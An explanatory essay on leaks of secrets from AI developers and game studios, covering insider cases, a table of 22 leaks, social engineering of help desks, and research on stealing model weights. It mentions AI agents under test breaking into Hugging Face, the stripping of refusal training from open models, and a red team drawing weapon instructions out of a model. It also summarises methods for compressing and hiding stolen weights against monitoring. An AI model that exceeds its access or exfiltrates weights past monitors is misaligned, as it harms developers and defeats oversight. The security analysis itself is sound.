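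Early in 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. Executives told staff about the breach in April 2023, but the public didn't learn of it until the Times reported it in July 2024.

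OpenAI said it had not announced the break-in because the hacker had taken no user or partner data, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system*. That reason is fair with regard to customers, who could have done nothing about stolen design details. OpenAI did not tell the FBI either, and Fortune (2024) reported that the hacker did not appear to have links to a foreign government. But the FBI was probably better placed than OpenAI to judge whom the hacker worked for, and other AI developers might have checked their own systems if they had known about the break-in.

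The stolen material included details about GPT-4, according to a Reuters investigation from November 2026 carried by The Indian Express. OpenAI replied that the hacker had seen only Slack channels open to the whole company. If both statements are true, OpenAI had been discussing its most advanced model in channels that every employee could read.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had similar worries. His memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" warned that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. He shared it with some board members after the break-in.

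### The recorder in the conference room

On 13 October 2026 the Justice Department announced that federal agents had arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national who was then an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors charged him with installing an audio recorder, concealed in toilet paper, in an executive conference room.

A court filing also alleges that Alfozan used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and learn which officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was allegedly in regular contact with a Saudi royal who had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. Prosecutors still have to prove these allegations, and Alfozan's lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

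If the allegations are true, he may have been at least as interested in OpenAI's business plans as in its technology. It is unclear how long the recorder had been in the room or whether it captured anything useful. Software that detects unusual file transfers would not have found the recorder, because a conversation in a meeting room does not cross the company's network.

### The dispute over OpenAI's openness

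Some former employees told Reuters that the recorder did not surprise them. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about lax security since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

Their main complaint was how much everyone could read. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, as Google does, and anyone with access to it could see details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of the company's research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. Three people added that employees often modified internal tools, such as the isolated environments for testing new models, without anyone checking the changes for security problems.

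OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said the main repository does not contain the weights or other critical details of its models, and that it now reviews its internal tools regularly. One of the five sources confirmed that OpenAI has also restricted access to sensitive research.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The employees described several years of practice, while OpenAI's answer is mostly about the present. OpenAI was also most specific about weights, whereas the employees worried about technical details that might help a competitor even without the weights. Whether the main repository is still too open depends on what OpenAI counts as a "critical detail". For example, a list of failed experiments might not qualify, though it could save a competitor months of work.

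The sources are anonymous and may have remembered the warnings that management ignored better than those it acted on. But OpenAI's behaviour suggests their concerns were justified. One of them said that in August 2026 the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to work on its security infrastructure. OpenAI would probably not have done that if it had been satisfied with its defences, though it had other reasons for concern that summer, because AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face.

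Openness also helps OpenAI attract researchers, many of whom come from universities where people discuss their work freely, and ideas from one project can help another. Restrictions take time, and Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. This pressure for speed may explain why years of warnings had so little effect, since a company notices immediately when a new access rule delays a model but may never learn which secrets the rule protected.

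### Why a confusing repository no longer protects much

OpenAI's main repository was so dense and complicated that it may have deterred some would-be thieves. Large repositories can be very hard to search. A thief would have to rely on keywords, because reading all two billion lines that Google's repository held in 2015 would take 63 years at one line a second without a break. An outsider may not know which keywords to try. Engineers might refer to a new training method only by a codename and spread its code across a dozen files, none marked as important. The company has time to notice the thief while he works out how those files fit together.

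AI agents, models that can carry out a series of steps by themselves, can do most of this work. A thief could ask one in ordinary language how the company trained its latest model, and might not need to understand the code. The agent could open likely files, follow references from one to the next and summarise what it found. Several agents could search different parts of the repository at once.

An agent still needs a login, but each login becomes more valuable. An employee may have access to hundreds of projects and never look at most of them. This excess access did little harm when an intruder using the account would have struggled to find their way around, but it is much riskier if an agent can go through every project in an afternoon.

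In July 2026 three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used a model made by Anthropic to break into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees. The firm said the researchers used this access to reach some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the main repository. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. The incident is good evidence that outsiders could get to the repository, but it doesn't show how much a thief could have learned there.

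The tools a company gives its own staff create a similar problem. An assistant that answers questions about internal documents can help dishonest employees as well as honest ones, as the allegations against Alfozan suggest. A company can at least limit the assistant to documents the person asking is already allowed to read, and keep a record of the questions. Prosecutors could describe what Alfozan allegedly looked for, so somebody probably had such a record.

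AI could also help defenders. Google had logged Ding's uploads but had far too many records for people to read, and an AI agent might have connected the converted notes, the trips to China and the badge. An intruder's agent that opens thousands of unrelated files should also be easy to spot if the company logs every read and checks the logs quickly enough.

### Mistral's stolen code

Mistral's source code was stolen in May 2026. In September someone offered Mistral code for sale, and the company denied that it had been breached again. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code on offer looked a lot like the code stolen in May.

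Mistral's denial is therefore plausible, since a thief can sell the same files repeatedly and has good reason to present old ones as new. The files' dates and contents would help settle the question, and Mistral can check them much more easily than a buyer can. If any of the code was written after the May theft, someone must have got in again or kept their access. If all of it was older, the seller was probably offering what the first thieves took.

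Stolen code also loses value to a competitor as the developer replaces it. But passwords or security flaws in the code could remain useful to attackers until Mistral fixes them.

### Are there spies inside the labs?

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said on a podcast that Chinese spies had already infiltrated both companies. When the host asked how sure he was, he said "90% sure", according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*.

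The article gives no evidence for this figure, so it is best treated as a measure of Coxon's own confidence. He worked at both companies and may know how carefully they vet new staff. He says they do very little vetting, which would make it easier for a spy to get hired but does not show that one has been. An ordinary researcher would also be unlikely to know about any secret investigation into his colleagues.

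The two court cases do not support his claim either. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government, and the allegations against Alfozan concern Saudi Arabia. Still, the lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that there are no spies. Google needed an outside tip to uncover Ding, even though he was promoting his own company on stage, and a trained agent would presumably be more careful.

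Coxon wants mandatory background checks and perhaps hiring restrictions like those for defence contractors. Checks might catch someone who already has ties to a foreign intelligence service, but they probably would not have stopped Ding. When Google hired him, he had lived in the United States for nine years and worked at two American chip-design companies. He started copying the files only three years later.

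## Why leaks happen despite strict controls

Most of the companies in the cases above had passwords, contracts and rules about who could see what, but their secrets still leaked. The table compares 22 of those leaks. The last column shows the time between the first known copying or exposure and the day the owner learned of it. Many of these figures are upper limits because the owner never gave a date.

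| Year | Case | What got out | Route | Apparent motive | Published? | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | *Half-Life 2* | Source code, maps | Intrusion | Curiosity, bragging | Yes | About two weeks |
| 2004 | Windows 2000 and NT 4.0 | Part of the source code | Partner exposure (probable) | Unknown | Yes | Up to 3½ years |
| 2011–13 | Xbox Underground | Console plans, code, prototypes | Intrusion | Curiosity, money | Partly | Up to 19 months |
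| 2012 | Windows 8 (Kibkalo) | Unreleased updates | Insider disclosure | Grievance | Partly | Up to a few months |
| 2016–18 | Apple's iBoot | Source code | Insider disclosure | Helping friends | Yes | Up to two years |
| 2018 | Nintendo's archive | Source code, builds | Intrusion (probable) | Unclear | Yes | About two months |
| 2020–21 | Microsoft (Solorigate) | Part of the source code | Intrusion | Spying | No | Unclear |
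| 2022 | NovelAI | Weights, code | Intrusion (probable) | Unknown | Yes | Unclear |
| 2022 | *Grand Theft Auto VI* videos | Footage, some code | Intrusion | Extortion, attention | Yes | Unclear |
| 2022–23 | Google (Ding) | Chip and data-centre documents | Insider disclosure | His own start-up | No | About 19 months |
| 2023 | OpenAI's messages | Technical details | Intrusion | Unknown | No | Up to four months |
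| 2023 | LLaMA | Weights | Partner exposure | Unknown | Yes | About a week |
| 2023 | Xbox court exhibits | Plans, emails | Accidental publication | None | Yes | Up to five days |
| 2023 | Insomniac | Builds, staff data | Intrusion | Extortion | Yes | Unclear |
| 2024 | Miqu | Weights | Partner exposure | Enthusiasm | Yes | A few days |
| 2024 | Game Freak | Staff data, code, plans | Intrusion | Unknown | Yes | Up to two months |
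| 2025 | iOS 26 design | Appearance of the software | Intrusion (alleged) | Money (alleged) | Yes, as drawings | Up to three months |
| 2026 | Anthropic's drafts | Unpublished web pages | Accidental publication | None | Partly | Unclear |
| 2026 | Claude Code | Source code | Accidental publication | None | Yes | About a day |
| 2026 | Claude Mythos | Use of the model | Partner exposure | Curiosity | No | Up to three weeks |
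| 2026 | Steam2 archive | Builds | Accidental publication (probable) | Unknown | Yes | Unclear |
| 2026 | *Grand Theft Auto VI* build | Footage, build | Unknown | Money, protest | Yes | Unclear |

No single route accounts for most of the leaks. Ten were intrusions, though some of these are only probable. Four leaks came through partners, four were published by accident and three were disclosed by insiders. Nobody has explained how CyberLeek got *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Money seems to have played a part in only six cases.

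How soon a company discovered a leak depended largely on how soon someone made it public or reported it. Mistral, Meta and Anthropic learned of the Miqu, LLaMA and Claude Code leaks within about a week because the files were on public websites. Google learned the extent of Ding's copying only after about 19 months, when an outsider tipped it off.

These patterns are tentative, partly because the motives often come from the thieves themselves.

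### The leaks nobody hears about

In 18 of the 22 cases, at least some of the material became public. The table includes the other four only because Microsoft announced a theft, prosecutors charged Ding, and people told reporters about the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic.

This could distort the picture. If every published leak became known but only one in ten unpublished leaks did, the four known unpublished cases would represent about 40 leaks, more than twice the number of published ones. The one-in-ten rate is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real rate.

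Official inquiries have the same problem. For its *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups (2023)*, the Cyber Safety Review Board approached only victims that had already gone public, and some of them declined to take part. The Board also complained of "chronic underreporting" by companies. The record therefore probably overstates both the share of leakers who want attention and how quickly leaks are usually discovered.

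### The number of people with access

The more people who can read a secret, the more likely it is to leak, even if each person is very unlikely to leak it. The formula used above for LLaMA's recipients, 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, also gives the chance that at least one of N employees leaks in a given year, if each has a probability p of leaking regardless of what the others do. With 5,000 people and a p of one in 10,000, the chance of a leak is about 39% in one year and 78% over three. To get the three-year risk below 5%, the company would have to cut the group to about 170 people.

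The value of p is only illustrative, and people don't leak independently of each other. A round of redundancies can anger hundreds of employees at once. Suppose nobody leaks in nine years out of ten, but in the tenth each person has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking. The average is still one in 10,000, but the chance of a leak in a randomly chosen year falls from 39% to about 10%. In that tenth year, though, the company should expect about five leaks. One leak can also prompt others, as it did among the fans who held Nintendo's files.

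In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, Grimes (2016) used real secrets to try to estimate p, the chance that any one person who knows a secret exposes it in a given year. He wanted to show that a large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, would soon come out. He treated leaks as independent random events and put the chance of exposure within t years at 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)), where N is the number of people who know the secret.

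He used three secrets that insiders had exposed: the American government's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study, in which doctors withheld treatment from men with syphilis, and the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests. For each, he took the number of people who might have known and the number of years until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by then. This gave values of p from about one in 244,000 to one in 4,100 a year.

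Grimes's formula gives somewhat lower risks than the simpler one. For the company with 5,000 people and a p of one in 10,000, it gives 33% in one year and 69% in three. This is because Grimes treated the yearly chance of at least one leak as the average number of leaks per year, which limits that average to one. Under his formula, even a secret shared by millions of people would take about three years to reach a 95% chance of exposure, which seems far too slow.

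Critics also found a mistake in how Grimes handled groups that shrink over time. His curves for such groups eventually fell, as if an exposed secret could become secret again. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the equations and said his conclusions stood, because they assumed a constant number of people. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, agreed that the mistake made little difference to his conclusions.

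Robbins's objections to the data are more serious. There are only three cases, and the numbers of people involved are guesses. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency, although perhaps only hundreds knew about the programme. Grimes deliberately chose high numbers because they lower p, which favours the conspirators.

But all three secrets had also come out. Skepchick's *No, Scientists Didn't Disprove Conspiracy Theories with Math* compares relying on exposed secrets to judging toupees only by the ones people notice, which are bound to be the bad ones. Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) argues more formally that nobody can work out what share of secrets come out without knowing how many never have. Grimes admitted that this might make his estimates of p too high, but thought his other cautious assumptions outweighed it.

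The range is too wide to be much use to a company. With 5,000 people, Grimes's lowest p gives a 2% chance of exposure in a year and his highest gives 51%. His cases also involved wrongdoing, so people had a moral reason to speak out that an employee who knows the ending of a video game lacks. But Grimes left out exposure by outsiders, who were responsible for nearly half the leaks in the table.

He thought that secrets probably last more because few people know them than because those people are unusually discreet. This conclusion is more robust than his numbers, since any formula of this kind will show the risk rising with the number of people who know. Hagen notes, however, that some people keep secrets professionally, so p varies a great deal between groups, and that many secrets need to last only until they have served their purpose. A studio that will announce its game in six months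 has a much easier task than one that must protect its source code for 20 years.

### Logins and help desks

Outsiders can gain access by passing for employees, without help from a disloyal insider. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard from nearly 40 organisations and individuals about how Lapsus$ and similar groups did this. The groups learned about a company's staff and procedures from public sources, then called its support desk and talked someone into resetting a login. They also sent employees repeated login requests, sometimes late at night, until someone approved one.

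Attackers had employees' phone numbers transferred to their own devices so they could receive login codes sent by text message. Some bribed phone shop staff to make the transfer, and the Board heard of people accepting as little as $500 to $1,000.

When the attackers exploited software flaws, fixes were already available. Once inside, they found their way around by reading the company's own instructions, chat messages and support requests, which help an intruder as much as they help a new employee.

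In 2021, hackers stole about 780 gigabytes of data from Electronic Arts, including the source code of *FIFA 21*. They told Motherboard that they paid $10 for a stolen login cookie, which got them into the company's Slack. They said they then told IT support that they had lost a phone at a party, and support gave them access to the network. Support staff have to help employees who can't log in, and they can't easily tell those employees from a thief with a plausible story.

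This kind of deception does not always work. According to the Board, Lapsus$ failed against some companies, and the ones that resisted best had stronger multi-factor authentication or quickly detected unusual account activity.

Attackers may also be relying less on stolen logins. In Verizon's 2026 study of data breaches, they got in through software flaws in 31% of cases and by abusing logins in 13%, according to eSecurity Planet. Flaws overtook stolen logins for the first time in the study's 19 years (Verizon, 2026). People still contributed to 62% of the breaches, for example by falling for a trick later in the attack. The data is from 2025 and covers every kind of organisation, so these shares may differ at games studios and AI developers.

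### Copies held by partners

A company has little say over whom its suppliers hire or how they store files. Everyone at a supplier who can open the file counts towards N in the formula above, even if the company has never heard of them.

Verizon's studies suggest that this problem is growing quickly. The share of breaches involving a third party doubled from 15% to 30% in the 2025 edition, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025), and rose to 48% in the 2026 edition, according to Expert Insights' *Supply Chain Breaches Surge 60% To Hit Half Of All Incidents* (2026). Some of the rise could come from investigators paying more attention to suppliers. "Involving" a third party is also a broad term, and does not mean the supplier held the stolen files or was at fault.

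One reason for the increase may be that a single supplier can give attackers access to many customers. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that attackers favoured outsourcing firms, phone companies and providers of online software for this reason. Yet the companies that relied on such firms did not always include them in their risk assessments.

The owner may also hear about a problem late, because the supplier has to notice it first and then decide whom to tell. For example, Mainsoft's copy of the Windows code was three and a half years old when it appeared online.

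Apple's experience with its factories and offices suggests that tighter control over partners does not necessarily reduce leaks overall. A company that concentrates on its suppliers could still lose the same secret through an employee.

### Publishing by mistake

The people who exposed Anthropic's drafts, the Claude Code source and the Xbox plans did so by accident. Threats of dismissal or prison can't deter someone who doesn't know they are leaking. In its article *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, CIS, a non-profit that publishes security guidelines, calls wrongly configured systems one of the "most persistent and preventable" causes of trouble.

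Leaks persist partly because publishing is routine. A software company may release updates every day, and each release is another chance to include the wrong file. If one release in 1,000 did, a company with daily releases would have about a 31% chance of making the mistake at least once in a given year.

Mistakes of this kind are also hard to notice. If a programmer leaves out a file that a program needs, the program crashes and users complain within minutes. But a program that includes a file that should have stayed private works as usual, so ordinary testing doesn't catch the mistake. Claude Code ran normally with the source map in its package, and Microsoft's redacted exhibits presumably opened normally too.

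Most of the evidence here comes from individual cases. Verizon's figures do not measure how often companies publish their own unreleased products, and a company that notices the files before anyone else does can remove them without telling anyone.

### Exceptions to the rules

Strict controls get in the way of work, so people find ways around them. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that many organisations had trouble adopting stronger logins because they were awkward to use and did not fit the way people worked. It also heard that phone companies could not simply make it harder to move a number to a new phone, because customers lose their identification, travel abroad or need to get away from an abusive partner. These are good reasons for exceptions, but an impostor can falsely claim any of them.

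Capcom, the Japanese company behind *Resident Evil*, lost data to a ransomware group in 2020 because of an exception like this. Its investigation traced the attack to an old device for connecting to the company network from outside. Capcom had already introduced newer models, but its American subsidiary kept this one as an emergency backup because the pandemic had heavily strained the network. This was sensible at the time, but it left the attackers a way in that the newer devices were meant to close.

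Exceptions to controls tend to accumulate because the person who asks for one benefits immediately, while nobody gains much from removing it later. Exceptions can also make alarms less useful, as badge-swapping among Google's staff may have done in Ding's case.

Repairs fall behind in a similar way, because installing a fix may mean shutting down a system in use. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of them in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to do so rose from 32 to 43 days, according to Hive Security (2026), a blog summarising Verizon's study.

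Organisations can fall behind on fixing security flaws without having become careless. Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations patched more than before but that the number of threats grew faster. A security team in that position has to leave some flaws open, and it may choose the wrong ones.

### The audience for leaks

Lapsus$ had tens of thousands of followers on the messaging service Telegram. It announced its attacks there, advertised for insiders and held polls on which company to attack next. The group claimed it only wanted money, but according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, it rarely followed up its demands for payment. Researchers suggested it also wanted fame or amusement, and that humiliating a well-known company improved its standing among other criminals.

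Some of this audience also plays the games that leak. The Board cited studies in which young people began hacking between the ages of 10 and 15, often after learning to cheat in popular games. They learned the skills on online forums, where criminals also recruited. One researcher had seen a future member of Lapsus$, then 11 or 12, posting about breaking into networks. An unreleased game may impress a teenager like that more than a bank's customer list would, even though the list would sell for more.

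An extortionist's threat to publish stolen files works only if people want to see them. According to Tamindir's *Kingdom Come'un Yapımcısı Warhorse Siber Saldırıya Uğradı* (2026), Rhysida gave Insomniac seven days to pay 50 bitcoin and published 1.67 terabytes when the studio did not pay. The thieves who broke into CD Projekt in 2021 put the source code of *Cyberpunk 2077* and *The Witcher 3* up for auction after the studio refused to negotiate.

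Other leakers, such as CyberLeek, had a cause or said they did. A cause can also win support for a leak. When Nintendo's files came out, some people supported the leak because they wanted old games to be preserved.

Wanting an audience is probably a better explanation for why people publish stolen material than for why they steal it. Gembe broke into Valve because he wanted to know about *Half-Life 2*, and perhaps would have done so even with nobody to tell. Ding had no use for an audience. Without an audience, some thefts would still happen but fewer of them would become public, so a drop in published leaks would not prove that a company's secrets were any safer.

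### Two more leaks from 2026

Two incidents at other studios offer a small test of these explanations. In April 2026, about 120 gigabytes of files from a cancelled *Metro* game, including a playable build, appeared online. 4A Games, a studio founded in Ukraine, had reportedly dropped that version in 2022, according to Xboxdynasty's *Metro 4*. The files appeared shortly before the studio announced the game's replacement, *Metro 2039*.

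Like many of the cases in the table, this was an old asset with an eager audience, and it leaked just when interest was about to peak. The timing may have been deliberate, but nobody has established who took the files or how. 24 Канал's *Россияне слили в сеть билд отмененной видеоигры METRO 4* blamed Russian hackers because the download link led to a Russian hosting service. That is weak evidence, since people of any nationality can upload files there.

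Jon Bloch, the executive producer of *Metro 2039*, told GamesRadar+ (2026) that the leak was frustrating but had not affected work on the new game. "It sucks, but it could be worse," he said. Much of his team works in Kyiv, and he considered other events during the game's development much worse.

Warhorse Studios, the Czech maker of *Kingdom Come: Deliverance*, fits the pattern less well. It announced on 27 October 2026 that intruders had accessed its systems and company data. The studio was working on another *Kingdom Come* game and one set in the world of *The Lord of the Rings*, but did not say whether the intruders had reached either game. According to Tamindir, as of the following day nobody had claimed responsibility, and there was no known ransom demand or sign of the files online.

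Contreras (2026) reported in *Kingdom Come* that the break-in at Warhorse happened overnight. If so, the studio noticed it within hours, whereas Valve took about two weeks and Nintendo about two months. But Tamindir noted that Warhorse had not given a date for the attack, so the intruders may have been there much longer. If the studio's files never appear online, this will be one of the few quiet intrusions that the victim made public.

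## What differs when the asset is a trained model

An AI developer can lose source code, plans and staff records in the same ways as a games studio. Its model weights need separate treatment because a thief can use them almost immediately and the developer has to load them onto many machines to make money from them. The table compares weights with a game build and with source code.

| | Game build | Source code | Weights |
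|---|---|---|---|
| Ready to use on arrival | Usually, on the right console or PC | No, someone must first make a program from it | Yes, with a little code and enough chips |
| Runs without the owner's servers | Yes, apart from online modes | Usually, once made into a program | Yes |
| Owner can recall or patch a stolen copy | No | No, but the owner can fix the flaws it reveals | No |
| Safeguards a thief can remove | Copy protection | Any check written in the code | Training to refuse dangerous requests |
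| Where copies sit in normal use | With testers and console makers, then with customers | In the company's repository | In the memory of the machines that answer users |
| How long it stays valuable | Mostly until release | Sometimes decades | Until rivals offer something as good |

### Using a stolen copy

Axel Gembe had to change the stolen *Half-Life 2* code before the game would run, and fans who downloaded CyberLeek's copy of *Grand Theft Auto VI* had to wait days for its main program file. Someone with a complete set of model weights has less work to do, because free programs for running models already exist, though a model with an unusual design might also need some of the developer's own code.

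The main obstacle to using a stolen model is hardware. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte at one byte per parameter, so a thief whose chips have 46 gigabytes of memory each would need 22 of them just to hold it.

A stolen game lacks whatever depends on the publisher's servers, so Rockstar can keep pirated copies out of its online mode. A stolen language model is complete, so the thief can run it on computers disconnected from the internet, and the developer cannot see what anyone asks it.

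A company can't recall a copied file, but the owner of source code can often make the copy less useful. After the 2004 Windows leak, someone reported an Internet Explorer flaw that Microsoft had already fixed in a newer version, so customers who upgraded were safe from it. An AI developer can fix a dangerous fault in the model it runs for customers, but the fix doesn't change a stolen copy.

A thief can also undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Hobbyists do this to open-weight models, whose developers let anyone download the weights, and call it "abliteration". CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the word "abliterated". Peter Garraghan, the founder of Mindgard, told CBS that every open-weight model has such a version. Mindgard sells AI security,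 so he may be exaggerating, but the practice is clearly common.

Safeguards can fail in a closed model too, because users sometimes get around them through conversation. Mindgard did this with Kimi 2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, and within a week obtained bomb-making instructions and recipes for nerve agents. The developer of a closed model at least has a chance of noticing such conversations.

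More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a July letter that open weights also help defenders, who can study the models and use them to investigate attacks. Hugging Face used open weights to investigate a break-in when the safeguards on closed models blocked some of its work. But defenders need the weights to get these benefits, so a stolen model that a government keeps to itself has the risks of an open model without the benefits to the public.

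A model can now also act on computer networks itself, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face, so whoever steals one may gain a system capable of hacking.

### How quickly the value fades

The value of stolen weights to a competitor depends on the best model it could get legally. LLaMA, for example, was the best downloadable model for less than five months after it leaked.

By 2026 open-weight models had come close to the best closed ones in some respects. Moonshot released one of them, Kimi K3, in July. According to CBS News, Moonshot said K3 still trailed the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. These are Moonshot's own results, and developers can choose to publicise the tests their models do well on. The results also compare abilities, so they don't show how many months behind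 K3 is. But if they are broadly right, a competitor would gain little from stealing a closed model slightly weaker than K3, because the competitor could download K3 for free.

The danger of misuse fades more slowly, because a model that can help someone attack a power station still can after a better model comes out. The theft adds less to the total risk once anyone can download an equally capable model, but until then it may give the thief an ability that nobody else outside the company has. A government looking for flaws in another country's software could make a lot of progress in a few months.

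### Moving a terabyte

How much a model's size protects it depends on how fast the thief can send data. A one-terabyte file takes about 2.2 hours to send at one gigabit a second, roughly the speed of a fast home connection. A thief who sends only 100 gigabytes a day to avoid attention needs ten days, or one day if he can first shrink the file to a tenth of its size.

Outsiders have taken this much data from games companies before. The Steam2 archive came to at least 12 terabytes, which would take about 27 hours to transfer at one gigabit a second. Rhysida published 1.67 terabytes from Insomniac, and thieves took about 780 gigabytes from Electronic Arts. None of these companies is known to have strictly limited its outgoing data, and the Steam2 files may have come from an open server over several years. The cases therefore show that a terabyte can be stolen from an ordinary company, but they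 are a poor guide to what could be stolen from a developer that watches for large outgoing transfers.

### What compression changes

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tests how far a thief could shrink a model before sending it out. A thief can compress a model much more than a company that needs it to run quickly in everyday use, because the thief can accept a file that works badly at first and repair it later with some further training.

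The paper's claim of sixteenfold compression "with minimal trade-offs" rests on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues reduced it from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which is about fourteenfold compression. After the repair, it scored 54.9% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, compared with 56.5% for the original. The exam score doesn't reflect all of the damage, because the model also got worse at predicting ordinary web text, typically giving the correct next piece of text about a third less probability than before.

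A larger model, Qwen2-7B, lost far more when compressed to about a tenth of its size. Its exam score fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, and guessing would score about 25%. However, it received only a twentieth as much repair training as the small model, so this result does not show that larger models are harder to compress.

Brown and colleagues suspect the opposite and suggest that Llama 3 70B might shrink by a factor of 160. However, they measured only how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals and did not run full tests of whether the model still worked. A trillion-parameter model is 14 times larger than Llama 3 70B, and nobody outside the leading developers can easily test the method at that scale.

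The Qwen models also started at two bytes per parameter. A developer that stores its model at one byte per parameter has already halved the file, so the tenfold reduction in the example above would take it down to 0.8 bits per parameter. The small Qwen model scored 54.9% at 1.15 bits and 48.4% at 0.58 bits. On that evidence, a thief who cut the theft from ten days to one would probably get a damaged but still useful model.

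The paper also estimates how long a theft would take under difficult conditions. The thief has broken into a server that answers users, but he can't plug in a disk or openly send out a file. He has to hide the data in the answers to at most 200,000 accounts he controls, and the hidden data can make up no more than a tenth of what each account receives. The model has 1.8 trillion parameters and takes up 3.6 terabytes.

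If the service sends only text, the thief can move at most about 0.6 gigabytes a day. Stealing the full model would take more than 16 years, and stealing a version 32 times smaller would take about six months. If each user also receives one picture a day, the full model would take 118 days and the smaller version just under four days. Voice and video would shorten these times further because the thief would have more data to hide the model in.

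The number of accounts may be realistic. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, Anthropic says that networks reselling access to its models control hundreds of thousands of fraudulent accounts. The 32-fold compression is more doubtful because it exceeds the level at which even the small model began to lose accuracy.

If the developer has a probability p of noticing the thief each day, the thief has a (1 − p)ᵀ chance of finishing a theft that takes T days. Brown and colleagues set p at 0.1%. At that rate, compression makes little difference in the case with pictures, raising his chance from 89% to 99.6%. If p were 5%, compression would raise it from 0.2% to 83%. Compression therefore helps a thief most against a developer that is watching fairly carefully. The formula assumes that p stays the same however much he sends, but a thief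 who sends more each day would probably be easier to spot.

Brown and colleagues also examined changes a developer could make to the weights. Training a model to be harder to compress raised the thief's costs by only 3% to 10%. Constantly rearranging the weights without changing the model's answers was meant to stop a thief from combining pieces stolen at different times. The researchers found a way to undo this for one layer, though recovering a whole model looked much harder.

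They preferred a watermark that records when and where the developer loaded each copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute for one layer and survived further training intact, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. Like other watermarks, it would be more useful against someone who publishes the weights, as happened with Miqu, than against a spy.

### Weights on working machines

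A games company can keep its source code private even after release, because players need only the finished program. But an AI developer that sells a model's answers has to keep the model's weights in the memory of the chips that produce those answers, often in data centres that belong to other companies.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) argues that a model's weights are more exposed after training than during it. During training, the weights keep changing and stay on a few closely managed groups of machines. Afterwards, the same finished copy may sit in a chip's memory through millions of requests, so someone who can read only small parts of it at once has time to collect the rest.

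The paper describes three ways an outsider might read the weights without breaking into the developer's own software. They might control another computer on the data centre's network, control a chip that another customer rents on the same high-speed connections, or be in the building with equipment attached to the server itself.

Confidential computing, a protection built into some chips, allows only approved software to read the chip's memory and encrypts data on its way there. According to Jain and colleagues, it adds about 10% to 20% to response times, and a single machine without it creates a gap in the whole system. Confidential computing also leaves the weights unencrypted inside the chip's memory, where someone with physical access might be able to read them.

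CloakLM, the researchers' own program, scatters the pieces of a model around the memory. The software that runs the model can still find them, but a thief who copies the raw memory gets the pieces without their order. The researchers tried it on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. They rebuilt 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model from copied memory in about eight hours, but could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time when the model was protected by CloakLM. The protected models answered as fast as before, although they took longer to load.

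The test lasted only eight hours, but a spy could work on copied memory for months. The test also used attacks designed for ordinary memory, and someone who knew about CloakLM might find a better one. Jain and colleagues claim only that CloakLM makes theft harder.

CloakLM does not protect against an intruder who controls the server's operating system, because he could look up where the pieces are. The thief in the compression paper is in roughly that position, since he has already reached the unencrypted weights on the server. Many of the intruders in the earlier cases got in with a real employee's or developer's login. If such a login gives access to the weights, the thief does not need to read a chip's memory from outside.

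### Distillation

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without taking any files, by training its own model on that model's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own models this way to make smaller, cheaper versions. Controls on files can't stop an outsider from doing the same, because the developer sells the answers. A studio can imitate a rival's game by playing it, but its programmers still have to write the imitation, whereas distillation automates much of the work.

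In February 2026, OpenAI told a congressional committee that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, according to TechInformed. Anthropic has published the most detailed figures, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) and *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). The table shows the number of Claude exchanges that Anthropic attributed to each Chinese company.

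| Company | February report | September report |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
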